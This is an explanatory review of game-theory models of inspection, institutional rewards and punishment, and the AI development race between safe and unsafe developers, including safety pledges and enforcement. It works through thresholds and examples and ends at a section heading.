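Suppose 40% of growers violate and 10% of inspectors inspect. Growers gain by violating because inspections are rare, and inspectors gain by inspecting because violations are common, so both rates rise. When inspection passes 25%, violations start to fall, but inspection keeps rising until violations drop below 20%. Inspectors then find too few violations to justify the work and cut back. Once inspection falls below 25%, violations start to rise, and the cycle repeats.

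Under these equations, the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. If half of all inspectors inspect at a time when 20% of growers violate, the violation rate will swing between 6% and 42%, and the inspection rate between 8% and 50%. Over a full cycle, the violation rate still averages 20% and the inspection rate 25%. The violation rate x must average 20% because the inspection rate y returns to its starting value only if 5x − 1 averages zero.

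Doubling the fine to 8 lowers the balance point for inspection to 12.5% but leaves the violation rate at 20%. Violations fall at first, but then inspectors find fewer and inspect less, until violating is as worthwhile as before. George Tsebelis, who introduced the game, used it to illustrate what he called the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, the mistake of treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability.

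In this model, the authorities can lower the violation rate only by changing the inspectors' payoffs. Raising the reward from 5 to 10 cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10%. If inspectors kept the fines they collected, doubling the fine from 4 to 8 would also reduce violations, from 25% to 12.5%. The same arithmetic would apply if auditors of AI developers earned a fixed reward for finding violations.

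Ishikawa and Fontanari applied the game to crime in a finite population. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting, and repeated each setting 100,000 times. No citizen or inspector experimented, so each population eventually became uniform. Crime nearly always died out when fines were either very large or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at intermediate fines. With very large fines, the cycle of crime and inspection passes so close to zero crime that chance can easily eliminate the last criminals. With fines only slightly larger than the gain, the cycle passes close to universal inspection, and if chance eliminates the last inspectors who don't inspect, crime slowly disappears.

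These results show that the fine can matter in a finite population, but they are weak evidence for harsh penalties. In the model, the chance that one player copies another is the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible difference, so a very large fine for citizens also makes inspectors slower to change strategy. Crime could also return if a few citizens experimented with it.

The size of the fine stops mattering when there are very few inspectors per citizen. One citizen and one inspector can change strategy at each step, so each inspector gets to change far more often than each citizen. If crime starts below the balance point, all inspectors quickly stop inspecting and crime takes over. If it starts above, they all inspect and crime disappears, so a low initial crime rate can lead to a worse outcome than a high one.

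### What incentives cost

An institution can reward cooperators or punish defectors. In *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, Duong and Han (2021) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation when people copy each other by the Fermi rule and mutation is rare. In their model, spending θ raises a cooperator's payoff, or lowers a defector's, by θ.

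In the donation game with 100 people, b = 3 and c = 1, defectors earn 1.03 more than cooperators whatever the mix. An incentive of θ reduces this gap to 1.03 − θ, and the long-run odds of cooperation against defection become exp(99β(θ − 1.03)). If people are to cooperate for at least a share t of the time, the incentive must satisfy

θ ≥ 1.03 + ln(t/(1 − t)) / (99β)

| Target for cooperation | Smallest incentive at β = 0.1 | Smallest incentive at β = 0.01 |
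|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 99% | 1.49 | 5.67 |

Raising cooperation from 90% to 99% takes only a slightly larger incentive when people respond strongly to payoffs, but a much larger one when they barely respond.

A reward and a punishment of the same size have the same effect on behaviour in this model. The institution pays to reward each cooperator or to punish each defector, so rewards are cheap while cooperators are rare and punishment is cheap once defectors are rare. Duong and Han proved that rewards cost less than punishment if the incentive, θ, is below the payoff gap of 1.03, and more if it is above. Any target above 50% cooperation requires an incentive above 1.03, so punishment is the cheaper way to make cooperation the usual state.

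The total includes spending only while the population is mixed. If an institution kept rewarding everyone once the whole population cooperated, it would spend much more, whereas punishment would cost nothing because there would be no defectors. This strengthens the budget case for punishment, though the model also assumes that identifying defectors is free.

A larger incentive can cost less in total than the smallest sufficient one. An incentive of exactly 1.03 makes both strategies equally profitable, so the population drifts for a long time and the institution keeps paying. With 100 people and very strong selection, punishments slightly above 1.03 cost about half as much in total as punishments of exactly 1.03. Duong and Han found that when selection intensity is below a threshold, total spending always rises with the size of the incentive, θ, so the smallest incentive that meets the institution's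 target is cheapest. Above that threshold, spending can fall over some range as θ rises, and a larger incentive may be cheaper.

An institution can also adjust its payments as the mix of cooperators and defectors changes. According to *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), Han and Long Tran-Thanh showed in 2018 how rewards adjusted this way can guarantee a desired level of cooperation. To limit costs, an institution might start with rewards and move to punishment once most people cooperate. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) found that a similar sequence can arise without a planner. In very large populations, punishment funds rarely emerge even when people can opt out. But a fund that rewards both cooperators and those who pay for punishment can lead the population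 from free-riding to a punishment fund, after which the reward fund disappears.

### More cooperation, lower welfare

The cheapest way to raise cooperation may still leave people worse off. In the five-person game, a defector among four punishers deprives the group of a net gain of 2. The punishers then spend 4 to make the defector lose 4, so punishment reduces the group's total payoff by 8, four times the loss from the defection. Punishment benefits the group only if it prevents enough defection later. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that people cooperate more when others can punish them, but that groups need many interactions to make up for the losses from punishment.

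Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared peer punishment with peer reward among 50 players in a donation game, where a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff (c = 1) to give another player 2 (b = 2). Punishment usually produced more cooperation, while reward usually produced higher welfare. Making punishment harsher without the punisher giving up more payoff typically lowered welfare, whereas making rewards larger raised it.

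They found a similar contrast when an institution provided the incentives. Rewards and punishments that changed payoffs by the same amount led to the same level of cooperation. But punishment raised welfare above zero, its level when everyone defects, only if each unit spent reduced a defector's payoff by more than 2. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, proved that the incentive that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just closes the payoff gap, at least when selection is strong. For punishment, the best amount was often zero. To find a case where it wasn't, they used a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating.

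Punishment does so badly in these calculations partly because they count a fine as a complete loss. Real fines usually go to someone, such as a government that can spend them on public services. If the models counted this revenue, punishment would look better. Rewards look too good when a payment of 1 is worth more than 1 to its recipient, because welfare then rises with every further payment, even if everyone already cooperates.

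Incentives can also promote behaviour that isn't worth promoting. According to Han, sanctioning every unsafe developer in the AI race models suppresses some beneficial risk-taking.

But larger incentives can lower welfare even when cooperation itself is valuable. Han, Duong and Perc considered an institution that spends 1 for every 0.7 that reaches a cooperator. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, when only about half the population cooperated. With punishments that took 3 from a defector per unit spent, welfare was highest at about 80% cooperation. Larger incentives brought cooperation closer to 100% but cost more than the additional cooperation was worth. With a reward of 2.5, for example, practically everyone cooperates and earns 1 from the game, but each reward costs the institution 3.57. The net welfare per person is 1 + 2.5 − 3.57 = −0.07, slightly worse than if everyone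 defected and the institution did nothing.

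## When does a race select for unsafe development?

An oyster grower who skips disinfecting only saves money, but a company that skips safety work while developing AI also finishes sooner. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, finishing sooner can be worth far more than the money saved. Han and colleagues built the race model in *To regulate or not* around this speed advantage. In their model, developers copy successful rivals, whereas in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team sets its level of safety only once. Han and colleagues point out that even if there is no race, developers who believe there is one may neglect safety for fear of missing out.

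### The race model

Two developers compete to complete W steps of development. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and completes one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and completes s steps, where s, the *speed advantage*, is greater than 1. A developer who always chooses SAFE therefore needs W rounds to finish, while one who always chooses UNSAFE needs W/s.

In every round, developers together earn b from their intermediate products, which they share in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete all W steps also wins a prize, B, or half of it in a tie.

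Acting unsafely carries two risks. The first is that the developer is caught, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. It then earns nothing in that round, while a rival who isn't caught gets all of b. The second is that the developer loses everything it has gained, including the prize. For a developer who is always unsafe, the chance of this is p_r, the *disaster probability*. A developer who is unsafe half the time runs half this risk.

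The table gives your payoff in one round. The last two columns use Han and colleagues' usual values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| You / your rival | Payoff in one round | No detection (p_fo = 0) | p_fo = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE / SAFE | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| SAFE / UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE / SAFE | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE / UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

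Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU), or conditionally safe (CS). CS is the race's version of tit-for-tat. It starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move.

Fitness is a developer's average payoff per round over the whole race. Two AS developers finish together after W rounds and win B/2 each, which is B/(2W) per round. An AU developer who races against AS wins all of B in only W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. Write π(S, U) for the round payoff to a SAFE developer against an UNSAFE one, and so on. The full payoff matrix is then:

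| You / your rival | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π(S, S) | π(S, U) | B/(2W) + π(S, S) |
| AU | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + π(U, S)] | (1 − p_r)[sB/(2W) + π(U, U)] | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + m(U, S)] |
| CS | B/(2W) + π(S, S) | m(S, U) | B/(2W) + π(S, S) |

The two m terms cover races between AU and CS, in which CS acts safely in the first round and unsafely in all the others. The first round makes up a share s/W of such a race, so

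m(S, U) = (s/W)π(S, U) + (1 − s/W)π(U, U)

and m(U, S) is the same with π(U, S) in place of π(S, U).

### Short races

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, the market benefit per round. In their main example, B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the market 4. In a short race, the round payoffs hardly matter, and ignoring them gives two simple thresholds.

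Developers are better off if all of them are safe than if all of them are unsafe when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s

Which strategy imitation favours depends on risk dominance, so the comparison is between payoffs at an even split. An AS developer wins half the prize against AS and nothing against AU. An AU developer wins the whole prize against AS and half of it against AU, s times as fast, provided it avoids disaster. Imitation therefore favours safety when

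B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·3sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide races into three zones.

| Disaster probability | Better for developers as a group | Favoured by imitation | Han and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | all unsafe | unsafe | innovation zone |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | all safe | unsafe | dilemma zone |
| above 0.78 | all safe | safe | compliance zone |

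A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. At s = 3, they are 0.67 and 0.89, so developers will accept a disaster probability of nearly 90% to move three times as fast.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) concludes that only the dilemma zone needs regulation. In the compliance zone, developers end up acting safely without it, and in the innovation zone, punishing unsafe developers lowers welfare. A regulator would need to know s and p_r to tell the zones apart, and the paper concedes that data on both are scarce when a technology is new.

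Conditional strategies don't help here, although they greatly help cooperation in repeated games. The next table shows the full payoffs for a short race in the dilemma zone, with p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.5.

| You / your rival | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| AU | 60.5 | 30.6 | 60.6 |
| CS | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

A CS developer racing an AU developer falls behind only in the first round, as a tit-for-tat player does against a constant defector. After that it moves at the same speed as AU, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize. Its threat to become unsafe doesn't deter AU, which has already secured the lead by the time CS responds. Imitation therefore favours CS over AU only when the disaster probability is as high as AS would need.

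Detection is just as ineffective in a short race. A developer who gets caught loses its share of the market for that round but keeps its speed and its chance at the prize. Han and colleagues also considered developers who are shut out of the market for many rounds after being caught, and the thresholds for short races did not change.

### Prisoner's Dilemma or stag hunt?

The dilemma zone contains two different games, which become visible when the payoffs for AS and AU are expressed in units of B/(2W). Let a = (1 − p_r)s, the speed advantage multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Without the small round payoffs, the matrix becomes:

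| You / your rival | AS | AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 0 |
| AU | 2a | a |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if a is less than 1. A developer facing a safe rival does better by being unsafe if 2a exceeds 1, that is, if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5. Being unsafe is always better against an unsafe rival, because a is positive and a safe developer gets nothing.

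Between disaster probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67, the race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and safety dies out however common it is at the start. Above 0.67, the race is a stag hunt. If a share x of the population is safe, safe developers average x and unsafe ones average 2ax + a(1 − x), so safety spreads when

x > a/(1 − a)

| Disaster probability (s = 1.5) | a | Share of safe developers needed for safety to spread |
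|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | no share is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 18% |

This difference affects which measures would help. At p_r = 0.7, a developer would prefer to be safe if it could count on its rivals to be safe too, like the oyster growers who share all infections. But at p_r = 0.6, being certain that its rivals are safe gives a developer even more reason to skip safety and overtake them.

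The table also shows that an all-unsafe population in the compliance zone remains stable against small numbers of safe developers, even when 90% of unsafe developers lose everything. Imitation favours safety in this zone only in the sense that the population is safe most of the time over the very long run. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and the payoffs of the main example, a lone AS developer takes over an all-unsafe population about once in 1,100 attempts at p_r = 0.9. At p_r = 0.8, still in the compliance zone, it does so about once in 13 trillion attempts, so an industry that starts out unsafe could stay unsafe for any period of practical interest.

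Much of this comes from the zero in the matrix, which reflects a winner-takes-all race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for concentrating on such races when advanced AI may allow several products to coexist. If the slower developer kept some of the prize, the zero would become a positive number and safety would need a smaller share of the population to spread.

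### Long races

In a long race, the prize is so far off that developers live on what they earn each round. Han and colleagues use a million steps with the same prize of 10,000, which makes the prize worth only 0.01 per round. An all-safe population then earns b/2 − c per developer, and an all-unsafe one earns (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2. Safety is better for the group when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²))

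The formula no longer depends on the speed advantage, because two equally fast developers split the market equally whatever their speed. It depends instead on detection. CS is also now a useful strategy, since falling behind in the first of a million rounds does little harm. The table gives the disaster probability above which each condition holds, for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Detection probability | Safety is better for the group | Imitation favours AS over AU | Imitation favours CS over AU |
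|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

The dilemma is now the reverse of the one in short races. Suppose nobody detects unsafe work and the disaster probability is 0.4. Developers earn 1 each if all are safe and 1.2 if all are unsafe, but imitation favours CS over AU. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring developers less. If an unsafe developer stays shut out of the market long after being caught, this has the same effect as certain detection. In their calculations, some monitoring raises welfare only where disasters are likely, and even there an intermediate level does best.

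This conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that safety is very expensive. Without detection, unsafe development is better for the group only when the probability of disaster is below 2c/b, which is the cost of safety as a share of a safe developer's revenue. In the example, that share is half. If it were a tenth, the threshold would fall to 10%.

The other assumption concerns CS. Against AU, it acts unsafely in every round but the first, yet the matrix never multiplies its payoff by 1 − p_r. The model's verbal description makes the risk proportional to a developer's own unsafe actions, which would expose CS to nearly the full disaster probability. The 2021 paper ties the risk to the winner's violations instead, which would explain why CS escapes it. But when the prize is negligible, it is hard to see why coming second should protect anyone. If CS bore the same risk as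 AU, imitation would favour it when

π(S, S) + (1 − p_r)π(U, U) > 2(1 − p_r)π(U, U)

This simplifies to π(S, S) > (1 − p_r)π(U, U), which is the condition for safety to be better for the group. CS would then no longer spread where being unsafe is better for everyone. The rest of the reversed dilemma would come from AS, which spreads too easily only if detection is fairly common.

### More racers and shared disasters

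With more developers in a short race, it takes only one unsafe rival to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. An AS developer among N wins B/N if everybody else is safe and nothing otherwise. An unsafe developer shares the prize only with the other unsafe ones, so it gets all of B, B/2, B/3 and so on, depending on how many there are. Adding up these payoffs over all possible groups gives the condition for imitation to favour safety:

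1/N > (1 − p_r)·s·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

| Developers in each race (s = 1.5) | Safety is better for the group above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The first threshold doesn't move, so each additional developer expands the dilemma zone and shrinks the compliance zone. Adding developers affects the tipping point even more. At a disaster probability of 0.9, safety spreads in two-developer races once 18% of the population is safe, while the same calculation gives 87% for five-developer races.

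The number of developers has a different effect in long races. All developers share the market, b, but each pays the full cost of safety, c. With b = 6 and c = 1, five developers take in 1.2 each per round and have 0.2 left after paying for safety. Without detection, they would be better off if all of them were unsafe, unless the probability of disaster exceeded 83%. This threshold reflects the crowded market and expensive safety work more than the danger of the technology.

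So far, a disaster in the model has ruined only the developer who caused it. To check whether this matters, Han and colleagues let a safe developer lose a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. In short races, the thresholds stay the same for any γ, and the researchers describe their results as robust to shared disasters. The algebra is right, but the test is weak, because a safe developer who faces an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little payoff left to lose. In the earlier example, its payoff is 1.8 against the rival's 60.5, and a fully shared disaster reduces that 1.8 to 0.72.

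In long races, where a safe developer has more to lose, sharing the disaster makes safe strategies less attractive, so more races end up unsafe. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because it shrinks the zone where developers act more safely than their own payoffs warrant. At γ = 1, the condition for CS is the same as if CS developers bore the risk of their own unsafe actions.

The extension also assumes that unsafe developers are not harmed by each other's disasters. The next table shows the results of removing that assumption from the two-developer matrix, for short races with s = 1.5 and disasters that strike the two developers independently.

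| What a disaster does | Safety is better for the group above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| ruins the developer who caused it (original model) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| ruins both developers | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| ruins one developer, and a surviving rival takes the prize | 0.58 | 0.59 |

If one developer's disaster ruins both, two unsafe developers keep their winnings only with probability (1 − p_r)², so the group is better off with safety at much lower risks. The risk at which imitation starts to favor safety falls far less, so the dilemma zone grows. In the last row, a safe developer can win if its unsafe rival fails, and two unsafe developers lose the prize only if both fail, so the dilemma nearly disappears. The original model assumes that the prize is lost when the developer who would have won it fails, which may fit a catastrophe but not a product recall.

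Models that assume a shared disaster can reach different conclusions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, both racing and holding back are equilibria when it is intermediate, and holding back is the only equilibrium when it is high. In Han and colleagues' short race, by contrast, being unsafe remains an equilibrium until disaster is almost certain. A likely reason is that in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firm in second place still earns profits, which it would lose in a disaster, and the leader can reduce the danger by pausing.

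The finding that each lab has a stronger incentive to race when there are more labs holds up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds this in a model where a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, because each lab gets the full advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

### Does speed make everyone better off?

The innovation zone is the most contentious part of the model, because it implies that safety rules can do harm even when a fifth or a quarter of unsafe developers end in disaster. That implication depends on how the model measures welfare. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), who use the same race model in *Both eyes open*, say that society prefers whatever outcome gives the companies the highest total payoff, with payoffs averaged over the length of the race.

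Averaging payoffs per round is enough to create the innovation zone. In the main example, ignoring the small round payoffs, two safe developers win 5,000 each in 100 rounds, or 50 per round. If they are unsafe and the disaster probability is 0.2, each expects to win only 4,000, but in 67 rounds, or 60 per round. The unsafe race therefore counts as better in the model, although each developer expects to win 1,000 less. If welfare were measured by expected winnings over the whole race, safety would be better for the group at any disaster probability above zero. Imitation based on these totals would favour safety only above 0.67, so the dilemma zone would stretch from 0 to 0.67 and there would be no innovation zone.

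Payoffs per round are the right measure if a new race starts as soon as the last one ends. Over 300 rounds, each developer could then win 15,000 from three safe races or 18,000 from four and a half unsafe ones. But this assumes that equally valuable prizes keep coming and that a developer can enter the next race unharmed after a disaster. Neither assumption fits a race for lasting supremacy very well.

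Economists usually account for time by discounting later payoffs. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month. If a round in Han and colleagues' race lasts a month, an unsafe developer finishes 33 months earlier. At Gan's rate, this makes the prize worth about 9% more, compared with 50% more when payoffs are averaged. Being unsafe would then be better for the group only if the probability of disaster were below 8%, and imitation would favour safety if it were above 69%.

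When time matters this little and a catastrophe destroys everyone's stake, developers can gain from going much more slowly. Gan's illustrative calibration assumes, based on a published scenario, that labs at full speed get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that maximises the joint payoff of three labs, the stage takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. These figures come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but they show how much the case for speed depends on the value placed on time.

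The welfare measure also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) defends the focus on private risk by arguing that the dangers of a race in a particular area of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively, but the payoffs don't include users' losses. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also keeps the risk private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, many potential harms from AI affect third parties, which is one reason companies may invest too little in preventing them.

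Outside harm is easy to add to the first threshold. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders h times as much as it costs the developer. Even with payoffs averaged per round, being safe is then better for society when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

For s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 33% to 17% if outsiders lose as much as the developer, and to 3% if they lose ten times as much. Developers behave the same because their own payoffs haven't changed. In the tenfold case, the dilemma zone would run from 3% to 78% and include most of the range labelled beneficial innovation in the original model. The shared-disaster extension can't account for this because it spreads the harm only among the racers.

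Outsiders can also gain from speed, for example when patients get a new treatment sooner, and counting these gains would raise the threshold again. Gan warns that even the pace that is best for all labs together is not a social optimum, because it ignores both the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to outsiders are a reason to put reducing risk ahead of avoiding over-regulation.

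## Can incentives, pledges or network position make a race safer?

In a short race, catching an unsafe developer changes little, because the developer loses a round's revenue but keeps its lead. To make such a race safer, a measure has to change who finishes first or whose behaviour others copy. Researchers have extended the race model in three such ways, letting developers change each other's speed, sign safety pledges before the start, or race in networks where some have far more rivals than others.

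Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the earlier short race (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5). Its dilemma zone covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. The examples leave out the small round payoffs and give winnings in units of 50 per round, the amount each of two safe developers wins.

### Slowing down unsafe rivals

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds a *punisher*, which always plays SAFE. If the rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by s_β and loses s_α of its own. For example, it might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate.

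Suppose both lose the same amount, and that this is less than s. The unsafe developer then still wins, but at a speed of s − s_α. It expects 2(1 − p_r)(s − s_α) against a punisher and (1 − p_r)s against another unsafe developer. A punisher wins 1 against another punisher and nothing against an unsafe developer. Comparing the two at an even split, imitation favours punishers when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α)

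This leaves out the first round, in which nobody has punished anyone yet.

| Speed the punisher loses | Speed the unsafe rival loses | Imitation favours punishers above | Share of punishers needed at p_r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | no share is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 1 | any risk | any share |

In the fourth row, both developers stop completely, so neither finishes. This is extremely wasteful, but it makes imitation favour punishers throughout the dilemma zone. According to the paper, punishment in ordinary social dilemmas promotes cooperation only when it takes much more from the offender than from the punisher. The race differs because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it gives up almost nothing by slowing itself down too.

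Wasteful punishment still has a tipping point. A lone punisher in an unsafe industry wins nothing, while the others expect 0.6 each. In the last row, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5. The punisher therefore wins the race, and its strategy can spread from a single developer. This requires s_β > s − 1 + s_α.

Punishers also face the usual problem of second-order free riders, who here are the AS developers. AS developers can replace punishers by chance. Unsafe developers then replace them, and punishers in turn replace the unsafe developers.

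In the model, only safe developers can slow down their rivals, although the paper mentions that a company could also use cyberattacks to get ahead. The model also assumes that an AU developer who falls behind carries on as before. In a race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants who were behind chose UNSAFE more often. If companies react the same way, slowing down a developer that mixes safe and unsafe work could make it less safe.

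### Speeding up safe ones

A *rewarder* also always plays SAFE, but it speeds up a safe rival by s_β and loses s_α of its own speed. Two rewarders move at 1 + s_β − s_α, and imitation favours them over AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

Rewarding therefore improves on AS only if it adds more speed than it takes away. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, two rewarders move at a speed of 2.5, faster than unsafe developers, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

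But when a rewarder meets an AS developer, the reward lets the AS developer move at a speed of 4 and win the whole prize, which is worth 8 in these units. AS therefore always replaces rewarders, and in the dilemma zone AU then replaces AS. Rewarders are rare in the long run, but they help by temporarily making unsafe populations safe.

In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when giving a reward slowed the rewarder a lot but sped up the rival by much more. When both strategies were available, punishers displaced rewarders because punishers accept rewards without giving any.

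Profit-sharing is another possible incentive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question when schemes such as the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits widely, reduce competitive pressure. In the short-race model, giving half the prize to the public would not make developers any safer, because it would halve the winnings of safe and unsafe developers alike and the thresholds depend only on speed and risk. Sharing the prize with the losing developer would help, since the race would no longer be winner-takes-all.

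### Over-regulation

Punishers don't take the level of risk into account. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers facing each other each have an expected payoff of 67.5 per round, compared with 50 for each of two safe developers, so unsafe development is better in the model. Yet with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, a lone punisher among unsafe developers gets about 70 per round, because it overtakes each rival it meets. Punishers therefore spread, and the population ends up safe but with lower payoffs. The race literature calls this *over-regulation*, because sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have made developers better off.

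Rewards don't have this effect in the model. The paper therefore recommends rewards when the risk of a new technology is unknown, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft models or medical products. But rewards are harmless partly because they are weak. In the innovation zone, AS soon replaces any rewarders, and AU replaces AS.

Whether over-regulation is a problem depends on the welfare measure used to define the innovation zone, which is contested. For example, if a disaster makes outsiders lose ten times as much as the developer, it is right to punish unsafe developers when the probability of disaster is 10%.

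### Letting developers choose whether to sign

Han and colleagues looked for a sanction that would work in the dilemma zone without suppressing risk-taking in the innovation zone. In their pledge model, two developers can agree before a race to play SAFE throughout. The agreement holds only if both sign, and only those who break it face sanctions. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If either has not |
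|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | yes | safe, and slows a rival who breaks the pledge | unsafe |
| Non-punishing signatory | yes | safe | unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | no | – | unsafe |
| Safe non-signatory | no | – | safe |

The pledge avoids over-regulation because of how signatories treat open risk-takers. They play UNSAFE against them, so both sides expect (1 − p_r)s. Two open risk-takers expect the same from each other, while two signatories who keep their pledge win 1 each. If signing is free, signatories therefore do better exactly when

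1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s

This is also the condition under which safety is better for developers as a group. Developers do better by signing above this threshold and by refusing below it. Getting this result doesn't require a regulator to estimate the risk or the speed advantage.

A pledge also succeeds where the CS strategy failed, because a refusal to sign reveals an unsafe rival before the race starts rather than after the first round. The first signatory in an unsafe industry therefore loses nothing, and a second signatory gives both an advantage. With 100 developers, p_r = 0.6 and β = 1, a lone punishing signatory among open risk-takers takes over about one time in four, while a lone AS developer almost never does.

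The next table shows the share of time that developers are unsafe, calculated with the fixation formula for the same setting. Punishment here places little burden on the punisher (s_α = 0.3) and is effective (s_β = 1).

| Disaster probability | Better for developers | No punishment | Punishment of all unsafe developers | Punishment of broken pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | unsafe | 100% | 1% | 99% |
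| 0.6 | safe | 100% | 1% | 1% |

This works only if signatories are willing to act unsafely against developers who refuse to sign. If they stayed safe, a developer who openly took risks would beat them, just as AU beats AS. So in a race among many developers, a single refusal could release everyone from the pledge. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results for larger groups but leave group pledges to future work.

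### Who punishes, and how often must they catch cheats?

Peer enforcement works best when punishers lose little speed by punishing. If they lose as much speed as the cheats they punish, a lone punisher can't displace a population of cheats, who have all signed the pledge but don't punish each other. Han and colleagues found that cheats can then persist. Signatories who keep the pledge but don't punish also help cheats survive, because they can replace punishers by chance and then lose to cheats.

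When an institution enforces the pledge, signatories keep their full speed and nobody can free-ride by leaving punishment to others. The institution also slows both developers when two cheats meet. Han and colleagues compared sanctions of 1 and 0.5 and found results similar to those for peer punishment, though the smaller sanction was less effective in the dilemma zone. A sanction of 0.5 only slows a cheat to the safe speed of 1, so the cheat still wins the race with the lead it gained in the first round, before the sanction applied. The model leaves out the institution's running costs, which makes institutional enforcement look better in the comparison than it otherwise would.

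Both versions assume that every broken pledge leads to a sanction. Suppose instead that an institution catches each cheat early in the race with probability q. A pledge-keeper facing a cheat then wins the whole prize with probability q and nothing otherwise, as long as the sanction makes the cheat slower than the keeper. Imitation favours pledge-keepers over cheats when

1 + 2q > (1 − p_r)(3s − 2sq − q²s_β)

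With q = 0, this is the original condition for AS, so an unenforced pledge achieves nothing against cheats. For s = 1.5 and s_β = 1, the required detection rates are:

| Disaster probability | Smallest detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 12% |

These rates are fairly low because a caught cheat loses the race as well as a round's revenue. But the institution has to act early. A cheat moving at 1.5 steps per round finishes in round 67. If a sanction cuts its speed to 0.5 before round 50, the pledge-keeper still overtakes it. By round 50 the cheat has completed 75 of its 100 steps, and a later sanction would not stop it from winning. An audit that takes most of the race to complete would therefore deter little cheating, however accurate it was.

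### Races between unequally connected developers

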